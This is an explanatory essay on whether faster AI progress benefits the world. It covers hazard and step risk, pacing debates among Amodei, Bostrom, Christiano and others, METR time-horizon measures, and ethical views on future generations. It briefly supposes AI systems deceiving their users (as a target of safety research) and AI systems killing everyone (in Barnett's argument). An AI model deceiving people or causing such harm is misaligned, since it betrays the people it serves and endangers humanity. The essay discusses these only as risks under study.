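# Judging whether faster AI progress is beneficial, and how much strategy work goes into the question

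## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call them frontier developers. They compete to make each new system more capable than the last. The pace of AI progress is how quickly the best systems improve, measured in calendar time. Far fewer people work on whether a faster pace benefits the world than on how to achieve one.

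Suppose that every milestone AI would otherwise reach in the next ten years came two years sooner, including any AI-discovered treatment for Alzheimer's disease or system that designs its own successor without human help. Would the world be better off, and who is working that out? Some patients who would have died waiting for a treatment would live. Any new weapon that the same systems make possible would also come two years sooner, and governments and safety researchers would have two years less to prepare for it. Elections and the training of inspectors would not speed up to match. We can't infer from AI's usefulness so far whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

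### Three questions that often run together

People debating the pace of AI progress often conflate three questions: whether AI is good for the world, whether it would be better for AI to come faster, and whether a particular measure to slow it down would do more good than harm. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. Someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still prefer to get them later and more safely. The same person can oppose a moratorium in one country because they expect developers elsewhere to carry on and take the lead.

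People in the dispute hold such combinations of views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concludes that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland also wants slower progress, but through a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. He favors a pause because he thinks that making the risk very small takes many years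 of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

People can call for a ban on AI without believing that AI is bad in itself. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global prohibition on advanced AI. But according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) after a very long delay.

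A simple test shows which question an objection belongs to, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) contains a version of it. Readers who oppose restraint mainly because they find the danger far-fetched can ask whether they would still oppose it if they came to believe in the danger. If they would not, their objection was to the estimate of risk and had little to do with slowing down.

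Amodei also criticizes people who treat building AI as a gamble with fixed odds. The odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This bears directly on the two-year question, because a faster pace may change the chance of disaster as well as when the world faces that risk.

### Capability work, safety research and strategy work

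Capability work is research, engineering and computing spent on making AI systems able to do more, such as inventing a training method that gets a stronger model out of the same computers. Safety research is work on making AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as looking inside a trained model to find out whether it is deceiving its users. Strategy work is analysis of which developments in AI would be good for the world, at what pace and in what order. Bostrom's paper, for example, calculates when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive.

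These categories overlap. In an early essay on speeding up AI, Hobbhahn and Räuker observe that a team working on alignment (making an AI system's goals match humanity's) may accidentally find a more efficient training technique, and so hasten the progress it wanted more time to prepare for. They also roughly estimated how research effort divides. A keyword search for papers from 2021 found 533 on AI safety, against 35,000 to 47,000 on machine learning and AI in general, or about one in a hundred. They did not count strategy work, and they concede that their method is not the best and that counting money or employees might give a different share.

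### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

Reasoning about delay requires a way to express danger that builds up over time. The usual measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet.

Take a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. The chance of getting through one month unharmed is 0.99. The chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, which comes to 0.886, and so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the year is 1 − 0.886, or about 11 percent. In general, with a constant hazard rate *h* and *n* periods, the chance is

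1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

Adding up the monthly figures gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the sum counts December's risk even in cases where the catastrophe already happened in March. The error is small over one year, but over ten years addition gives an impossible 120 percent, when the correct answer is about 70 percent. A hazard rate can also rise as dangerous technology spreads or fall as defences improve, and then each month needs its own figure.

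Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes with the transition to a new condition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as Binder (2021) explains in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

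Bostrom's later paper gives the example of a patient with advanced heart disease, who faces a small risk every day that adds up until the disease is treated. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk, but the patient faces it only once. Whether and when to operate depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

If milestones come two years sooner and AI would end some dangerous condition, the world spends 24 fewer months in that condition. At a risk of 0.01 a month, this avoids a total risk of about 21 percent, which is the simplest argument for speed. The danger may instead lie in the step itself. If the first superintelligent system carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, building it two years earlier doesn't change that chance unless people would have used the two years to reduce it. For this reason, the EA Forum entry, which describes AI as perhaps the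 clearest step risk, finds no presumption for or against postponing a step risk.

That classification is a little too simple, because AI could also *begin* a dangerous condition, such as a period when many groups own systems that can break into computer networks and defences lag behind. The risk would then accumulate each month, as it does with asteroids, but only after the systems arrive. It would depend on how long defences lagged, and faster progress could shorten or lengthen that period, depending on whether it helped defence or attack more.

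### A short history of the question

Writers on the future of technology asked whether faster progress is beneficial well before AI systems were advanced enough to be worth slowing down. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in two essays, *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013) and *On progress and prosperity* (2014), that faster progress in general helps people in the near future a great deal but helps the distant future rather little. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished state risks from step risks and set out the principle that the world should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For years afterwards, few of the people who feared extinction from AI considered deliberately slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that they had dismissed the idea without much thought.

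The idea became a public demand in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world and safety researchers could have learned little from them in the extra months. By 2026 Amodei had come to think that current models were worth taking extra time to study, and that the need to do so was urgent because AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI. In July of that year more than 1,200 employees of the frontier developers Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (Nolan 2026). There is still no agreement. Bostrom's paper of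 the same year favours, under many assumptions, moving fast and pausing only briefly before full use. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as a plea for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*.

### An early list of considerations

Hobbhahn and Räuker set out much of what divides people before the demand for a pause became public. They considered how people who care about safety should regard acceleration caused by their own work, rather than the pace of the whole field, and distinguished four attitudes. One can *avoid* all acceleration because advanced AI might be terrible. One can *tolerate* some as a side effect of useful safety research on the strongest models. One can seek *control* by putting safety-minded organisations at the front so that they decide who gets access. Or one can *welcome* acceleration, which makes sense to somebody confident that alignment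 is solved or will be in time. The table below lists the considerations they raised and the attitude each one supports.

| If this is true | it favours |
|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard and needs as much time as possible | avoid |
| Alignment is easier than expected, or gets easier with larger models | tolerate or control |
| Safety researchers can noticeably change the overall speed of AI | avoid or control |
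| Methods leak, or a success shows others what is feasible | avoid |
| The public adopts whichever system performs best | tolerate |
| Safety-minded developers can set conditions for access to their technology | control |
| Other developers are reckless | control |
| Transformative AI is near | avoid |
| Transformative AI is far off, so that others have longer to do harm | tolerate or control |
| A hostile or unstable government may get there first | control |
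| A project has a clear plan for turning acceleration into better alignment | tolerate or control |
| Future systems will be extremely powerful | avoid before alignment is solved, welcome afterwards |

Hobbhahn and Räuker could not identify any of these attitudes as clearly superior, because the list gives the direction of each consideration but not its size. A reader who accepts both that alignment is very hard and that other developers are reckless gets conflicting advice and no way to decide which should prevail. Hobbhahn and Räuker suspected that closer study might show that some considerations completely dominate others.

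Much of the table depends on there being rivals. Hobbhahn and Räuker think that if everyone in AI worked on alignment, the default would be to avoid acceleration, and that the case for tolerating acceleration or seeking control comes from the presence of people who don't work on it. Not every row applies to a world where all milestones arrive two years sooner. The difficulty of alignment and the power of future systems clearly apply, but whether one safety-minded company can set conditions for its competitors matters more for that company's own plans.

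To get from such a list to an answer, the considerations need sizes and an order. The judgement can proceed as follows:

1. State which change of pace is meant, how large it is and which kinds of AI it affects.
2. Choose whose interests count, and how far into the future.
3. Estimate what a year of delay costs in lives, health and income.
4. Estimate how much danger an extra year would remove.
5. Check which capabilities would arrive first, and whether society could absorb them.
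6. Allow for rivals who do not slow down, and for slowdowns that fail.
7. Combine the disputed estimates into a verdict, and look for the facts that would overturn it.

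## Stating which change of pace is being judged

In the two-year example, every milestone moves forward by the same amount, but real changes of pace are rarely so even. A lasting increase in research effort would bring distant milestones forward more than near ones, whereas a better way of prompting existing models might bring next year's products forward but barely change the timing of milestones in the 2030s. A person can consistently welcome one of these changes and oppose the other.

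### Kinds of speed-up

Suppose that, if nothing changes, AI becomes a competent assistant to laboratory scientists in year 2, does most AI research in year 6 and reaches superintelligence in year 8. These dates are only for the arithmetic.

| Change of pace | Laboratory assistant | AI does most AI research | Superintelligence | Years between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
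| Everything a year sooner | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Rate a quarter higher throughout | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Near-term systems a year sooner, later ones half a year | 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Double speed once AI does most AI research | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| One lagging developer catches up | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in year 8, it could arrive in year 7 because every milestone comes a year sooner or because progress doubles in speed at the end. A patient whose cure depends on superintelligence gains a year either way. But safety researchers have two years to study AI systems that design their own successors under the first change, and only one under the second. Someone who thinks those years are the most useful for safety research could accept the first change and reject the second. A higher rate of progress throughout would shorten every interval and bring later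 milestones forward by more. At a rate 25% higher, for example, a milestone due in year 20 would come four years early.

When a lagging developer catches up, it changes how many companies are at the frontier and how careful they are, but the best systems in the world don't improve any sooner. In practice, a strong developer usually also advances the frontier a little. Christiano weighed both effects in 2023 and thought OpenAI was probably bad for humanity's chances of survival. Christiano thought Anthropic could more easily be good on balance, because it accelerated the field less and had a more credible claim to be safer than the alternatives.

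Calls to slow down are ambiguous in the same way. Grace counts a general loss of speed (from a fall in funding, for example) as slowing down, but also a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, or a halt to one type of system until people are confident it is safe. Such a halt could leave the rest of AI moving as fast as before.

### How researchers measure the pace

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of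 a task, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes several times faster than a person.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

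The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and finds that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

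The range of tasks is also narrow. A researcher who helped create the measure noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen (METR, 2026). Doubling the horizon doesn't mean twice as much automation, because the remaining failures may be harder for people to fix. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

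The other common measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that it can place models that took different tests on one scale. It set the scale by assigning 130 points to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score has no meaning on its own, but a faster rise in scores over time indicates faster progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon.

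An overall score can hide differences between fields. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Developers can also train for the benchmarks. In November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

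The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended the point with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, horizons that people had extrapolated from the index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using either measure to predict when AI will do a scientist's whole job. It is a weaker objection to using them to detect a change of pace if the gap between tests and real work stays about the same, though Naam argues that the gap is growing.

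### Speed from automated AI research

The change of pace studied most closely in late 2026 is the speedup from AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on close access to one frontier developer. Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

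In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency with which the training method uses it. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for other splits and uses a range of two to three times.

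Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if that computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate would therefore take four times the labour, and tripling it nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. That is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

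If this acceleration causes further acceleration, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anyone judging the pace is then mostly judging the time between automated research and whatever follows it, which is the last column of the table.

Even with such data, a single jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting change of rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that it also fits a substantial jump, when the company introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation. The difference matters because a jump worth six months brings every later milestone forward by six months, while a higher rate brings each one forward by more than the last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch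 AI's index, includes a way to detect accelerations, but it looks for a single date at which the slope changes. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

### Would others have done it anyway?

These measures track the whole field. To judge one project or one company's decision, we need to know what would have happened without it. Christiano argued about this in 2023 with writers from Conjecture, an AI safety company, in the comments on their post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*.

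Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano, who helped to develop the method, argued that it had done little to speed up AI. He reasoned that other techniques worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have introduced it. By this replaceability argument, a discovery that others would have made six months later brings progress forward by six months at most.

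The Conjecture writers replied that people overestimate how soon others will discover what they themselves find obvious. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, and they faced little commercial pressure. According to the post, chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning) took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game. Christiano disputed this history, saying that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that laboratories had already discussed it many times, so the delay made almost no difference.

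They also argued that, because progress compounds, a small advance early on a rising curve can bring a dangerous system much closer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that this is wrong for the exponential curve they had drawn. If capability doubles every year, a technique that raises it by 10 percent brings every later threshold forward by log₂(1.1) years, about 50 days, whether the threshold is two years away or twenty. The step they called small was equal to a third to a half of all the time remaining in their graph.

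Shah's answer settles the question for exponential growth, but another commenter pointed out that it might not hold for a curve that rises faster. Suppose the rate of progress grows with the square of capability, so that the curve shoots up at a definite date. A 10 percent boost brings that date forward by about eleven months if it comes ten years before, but by only 33 days if it comes one year before, so early work has an outsized effect. In 2023 nobody had much evidence for such growth, but Cotra's account of AI speeding up its own development makes it a more serious possibility now.

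The Conjecture writers still worried that everyone would excuse themselves in the same way and the small accelerations would add up. Christiano's estimate addresses this because it covers safety researchers as a group. It multiplies their share of all AI researchers (1 to 10 percent), the speed they add to capabilities by accident as a fraction of what they would add by trying (10 percent), and the harm of a month's faster capabilities relative to the good of a month's faster safety research (10 times). With these values, the product is between 1 and 10 percent, so the accidental harm cancels at most a tenth of the good.

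Christiano thought many people in AI safety would put *B* nearer 100 percent, which makes the estimated harm ten times larger. The estimate applies only to acceleration that is a side effect of other work. The Conjecture writers were more worried about people who advance capabilities on purpose and justify it as helping safety. Christiano agreed that accelerating AI is generally bad in that case.

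### What a year gained now does to later years

Christiano estimated that if a project brings today's AI forward by a year, later systems would come only half a year sooner. Progress also depends on companies raising money, manufacturers making more chips, people training for the field and businesses building products. Better AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they take time of their own.

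This changes the sum. Say that a year gained now brings later systems forward by *s* years. The world loses one year of early preparation and gets back 1 − *s* years of preparation later, when the systems are closer to being dangerous. It breaks even if a later year is worth

1 / (1 − *s*)

early years. With Christiano's *s* of 0.5, a later year has to be worth two early ones. If *s* is 0.8, it has to be worth five.

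Later years may well be worth that much more, because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments pay more attention as the risk becomes immediate. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average year did not differ by that much.

Christiano concluded that faster progress had probably been good for the world until around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and bad since then. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, developers would have used up the easy gains earlier and would have been scaling up more slowly by 2018, giving the world longer to respond. The Conjecture writers put the turning point at about GPT-2, because they thought the success of these models had committed the field to a dangerous kind of AI that it might otherwise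 have avoided. Christiano held the view loosely, and thought it fairly likely that safety work in 2023 would turn out to have mattered so little that faster progress then was good after all.

Giving up preparation time now to gain some later helps only if the earlier time is less valuable. If AI already does much of the research at a frontier developer, 2026 may be one of the valuable later years. In that case, accelerating now would lose about as much preparation time as it could gain.

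### The overhang argument

The half-year estimate is a mild form of a more general argument against slowing down. While developers hold back, unused chips and ideas accumulate. When the slowdown ends, developers use them all at once, capabilities jump, and society has less warning than if the same progress had come gradually. Some people conclude it is safer to get as much as possible out of each generation of models as it appears.

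The argument about a chip overhang assumes that manufacturers keep producing chips for AI during the slowdown. They probably would if the limit applied only to training the largest models, since companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. A slowdown that reduced demand for AI services, or that restricted chips directly, would leave a smaller stock unless rival countries kept building theirs. The overhang also matters more if developers may use all of it as soon as the slowdown ends than if they must increase their computing power in stages.

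Researchers can test many ideas on small models with little computing power, but Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments matters about as much as labour, so a limit that covered experiments would also slow the accumulation of ideas. Christiano expected simple techniques to catch up fastest. Asking models to reason step by step, for example, requires no new factories, so suppressing such a technique gains little time.

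The Conjecture writers objected that using up an overhang is itself an advance in capabilities. Shah replied that nobody had denied this, and that the advance's drawback, less time for safety research, has to be weighed against its benefit, a smaller jump later. Another commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* said the benefit clearly outweighs the drawback when somebody will almost certainly use up the overhang eventually and doing it early won't attract investment or lead to further discoveries. In the ideal case, a button delivers half of the remaining research at once and then stops all research until the date when that half would otherwise have been finished. At the other extreme, using up the overhang is the only step left before a dangerous system, and doing it early is plainly a mistake.

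There is little evidence that faster progress now slows later progress. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, described preliminary, unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. If progress followed an underlying trend, a quieter period should follow a large advance. The group found no such effect, but its dataset was small, it had done no rigorous statistics, and the commenter still guessed that Christiano was right. More recent figures from Anthropic don't show a slowdown either. The company had presumably been using up its easier ideas at about twice the usual speed for a year, yet Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

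## Choosing whose interests count and over how long

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it should come faster. Suppose both believe that bringing AI forward by two years would save 120 million lives, roughly everyone who would otherwise die in that time, but would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. One percent of the 8 billion people alive is 80 million, so someone who counts only people alive now would choose speed, for an expected net gain of 40 million lives. Someone who also counts people who could be born later, and treats a life that never happens as equal to a life lost, would add one percent of those future people to the expected losses. This person would choose delay if survival would lead to more than 4 billion future people, or about thirty years of births at the present rate.

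### The person-affecting and impersonal views

On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then bad because it cuts their lives short, and the absence of later generations is no further loss. On the impersonal view, those missing lives are a loss too. The best-known version of the impersonal view is total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize total well-being over all time.

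In practice, the person-affecting view covers mostly people alive today and leaves out most children born in the 2040s. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg. A fast and a slow course for AI would therefore soon lead to different people being born, with hardly any of them born under both.

Someone can hold the person-affecting view without being selfish. They may give most of their income to strangers but doubt that creating new happy people helps anybody. A harder case for the view is a world where everyone becomes infertile overnight but lives out a happy life. The simplest version of the view implies that nothing has gone wrong, although most people would call this a catastrophe.

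One way to repair the person-affecting view is to count what living people want as well as how well their lives go. Häggström cares about future generations, and objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence leaves out such preferences. If most people want humanity to continue, extinction harms them beyond the years of life they lose. Counting this harm moves the view towards caution, by an amount that depends on how strongly people want humanity to continue compared with how strongly they want to stay alive themselves.

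Häggström also asks who may take such a risk on everybody's behalf, which is a separate question from how to weigh their interests. Requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes that developers should get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

### Arriving sooner or arriving somewhere better

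Many arguments for speed start from the fact that science, technology and economic growth have made lives longer and richer, so more progress, sooner, seems better still. In a 2014 essay on progress and prosperity, Christiano accepted this argument for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. He thought the benefits of progress were a dominant consideration for them, but he rejected the argument for everyone who comes later.

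Christiano's reason was that progress must level off. The economist Robin Hanson had shown that growth soon runs into physical limits. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in 10,000 years. The Milky Way contains roughly 10^68 atoms, so each atom would have to support a billion billion economies the size of today's. Growth therefore has to slow almost to nothing early in any very long future. People living after that will be about equally well off whether progress in our century was fast or slow. In Christiano's example, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but everything afterwards would have happened in the same way, a hundred years sooner.

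The long run does depend on whether humanity reaches that plateau and what life is like there. Christiano believed that people create almost all the problems that could do permanent damage. Faster progress gives them better means of solving such problems, but it also brings the problems forward at almost the same rate. He therefore considered the balance between the problems and the means of solving them about ten times as important as the overall speed. He wrote that faster AI progress would be a huge boon for people now alive, but that understanding where AI was heading was probably more important.

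The best reply is that some dangers, such as asteroids, would arrive at the same time however fast civilisation advances, and a more advanced civilisation could better stop them. Christiano put the combined risk from natural disasters and hostile aliens at less than 0.01 percent a year, and a commenter answered that this could still add up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. That is a good reason to prefer progress to stagnation, but it adds little to the case for getting progress a year sooner, because reaching a defence one year earlier removes only one year of exposure, or at most 0.01 percent.

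### Moving the whole curve a year earlier

Christiano's argument implies that an earlier arrival would barely affect the distant future. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether arriving earlier could be harmful. He worked out the mathematics in a book chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

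Ord graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time. The area under the curve from now until humanity ends is the total value of the future. Value can mean happiness minus suffering, or it can include things like knowledge and art, as long as it makes sense to add up value from different years.

Advancing all progress by a year moves the whole curve one year to the left. The first year drops out, because the world goes straight to the conditions of the second. The effect at the other end depends on what causes human extinction. If the sun burns out, the date is the same however fast people progress, so the world gains an extra year at the final level. If somebody invents a weapon that kills everyone, the weapon also comes a year sooner, and nothing replaces the lost year.

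Take a future of only five years, with made-up values that rise from 10 to 40 and then level off.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Progress a year sooner, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 170 |
| Progress a year sooner, end a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 130 |

With the same end date, the advance swaps a year worth 10 for a year worth 40 and adds 30. If the end comes sooner too, the world loses the year worth 10 and gets nothing for it. In general, let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end, and *t* the size of the advance in years. For small advances the change in total value is approximately

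(*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *t* with a fixed end date, and −*v*₀ × *t* if the end moves.

Neither formula includes the length of the future, so the advance would still add 30 or subtract 10 if the plateau lasted another million years.

The first four years are identical in the two rows with faster progress. People living through those years would see that life was better than it would have been otherwise, but they couldn't tell from this which row they were in. So even strong historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether faster progress is good overall. Forethought's essay concludes that the usual argument for advancing progress depends on a fact about humanity's end that the argument's supporters rarely mention, but it doesn't conclude that progress is bad.

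Even if we don't know whether the end date is fixed, the expected benefits and harms of an advance may not cancel out. If *p* is the chance that the end date is fixed, the advance is good on average whenever *p* is greater than *v*₀ / *v*ₑ. For the values in the table, *p* must be above 25 percent. If the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, it only has to be above 10 percent, and Ord's essay for Forethought calls this a promising way to save the case for progress. Someone who expects a splendid future and has no idea what will end it can still favour speed. But their case depends on a guess about the distant future, which the record of the last two centuries can't support.

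Ord acknowledges two exceptions. An advance may skip some of today's state risk, which could make it worthwhile even though it brings every later risk sooner. If the world today contains more bad than good, *v*₀ is negative and skipping a year is a gain. A reader of the essay who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the value of human lives drew that conclusion.

A permanently higher rate of progress has larger effects than a one-year advance. If faster progress also brings humanity's end sooner, a rate 1 percent higher fits the whole future into about 1 percent less time and loses about 1 percent of its total value. That loss grows with the length of the future, while the loss from a one-year advance does not. Ord doubts that many people are in a position to cause it, because the replaceability argument applies to most ways of speeding up progress.

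AI fits the model imperfectly, because laws and moral habits would not speed up with it. But if advancing everything together would be bad and advancing wisdom and institutions would be good, then advancing technology without them would be even worse, so this mismatch does not strengthen the case for faster AI progress.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's 2003 essay also starts from the impersonal view, and at first seems to support moving as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could sustain 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second before it settles the supercluster. If minds can run on computers, the loss rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

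But the risk that settlement never happens matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay settlement by years or decades. In a future of a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. Reducing the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, having AI two years sooner would not justify even an extra one-in-500-million chance of extinction. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make it their first priority to reduce existential risk, the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

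The argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. Ord makes a similar comparison for a future of a million years, a typical lifespan for a species. In that case, advancing progress by one year is worth roughly as much as raising humanity's chance of surviving its near-term dangers by one in a million, and Ord thinks raising that chance is much easier.

Many people find the conclusion hard to accept because it gives almost no weight to anyone alive today. Eight billion is less than a ten-trillionth of 10^23, so by this reasoning a policy that let every living person die early would be worth it for a tiny improvement in the odds. A committed utilitarian can reply that the future really is that large. Others take the result as evidence that simply adding up possible lives is the wrong way to make such decisions.

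Bostrom saw that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody now alive will survive to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each living person. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and neither speed nor safety automatically comes first. But he thought it unwise to put the chance that some living people will survive that long below 1 percent. Those people might gain billions of years of life, which they could lose either to a catastrophe or to old age while they waited, so someone with this view has to balance safety against speed.

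Bostrom weighs the considerations in detail in his 2026 paper and favours moving fast. But he has also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible overall view.

### The case for people alive now

Matthew Barnett favours accelerating AI because it could bring the billions of people alive today faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that only near-term effects like these are predictable enough to guide policy. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, despite having plenty of data. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years, and Barnett sees no reason to treat AI differently.

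Many people answer that AI is different because it could cause human extinction. Barnett replies that Bostrom's argument was about events that end all intelligent life, as a large asteroid might. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably go on to build a civilisation and might settle the galaxies. This would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but the 10^23 future lives could still exist, though they would not be human. Some object that such systems would not be conscious. Barnett answers that this objection assumes, without justification, that only biology can produce minds that matter.

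If extinction is counted as the loss of 8 billion lives, it can be weighed against the lives that AI would save. Barnett adds that most stories of AI causing extinction involve an extraordinarily capable system, and that a system able to invent the means to kill everyone could also find ways to halt ageing. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point.

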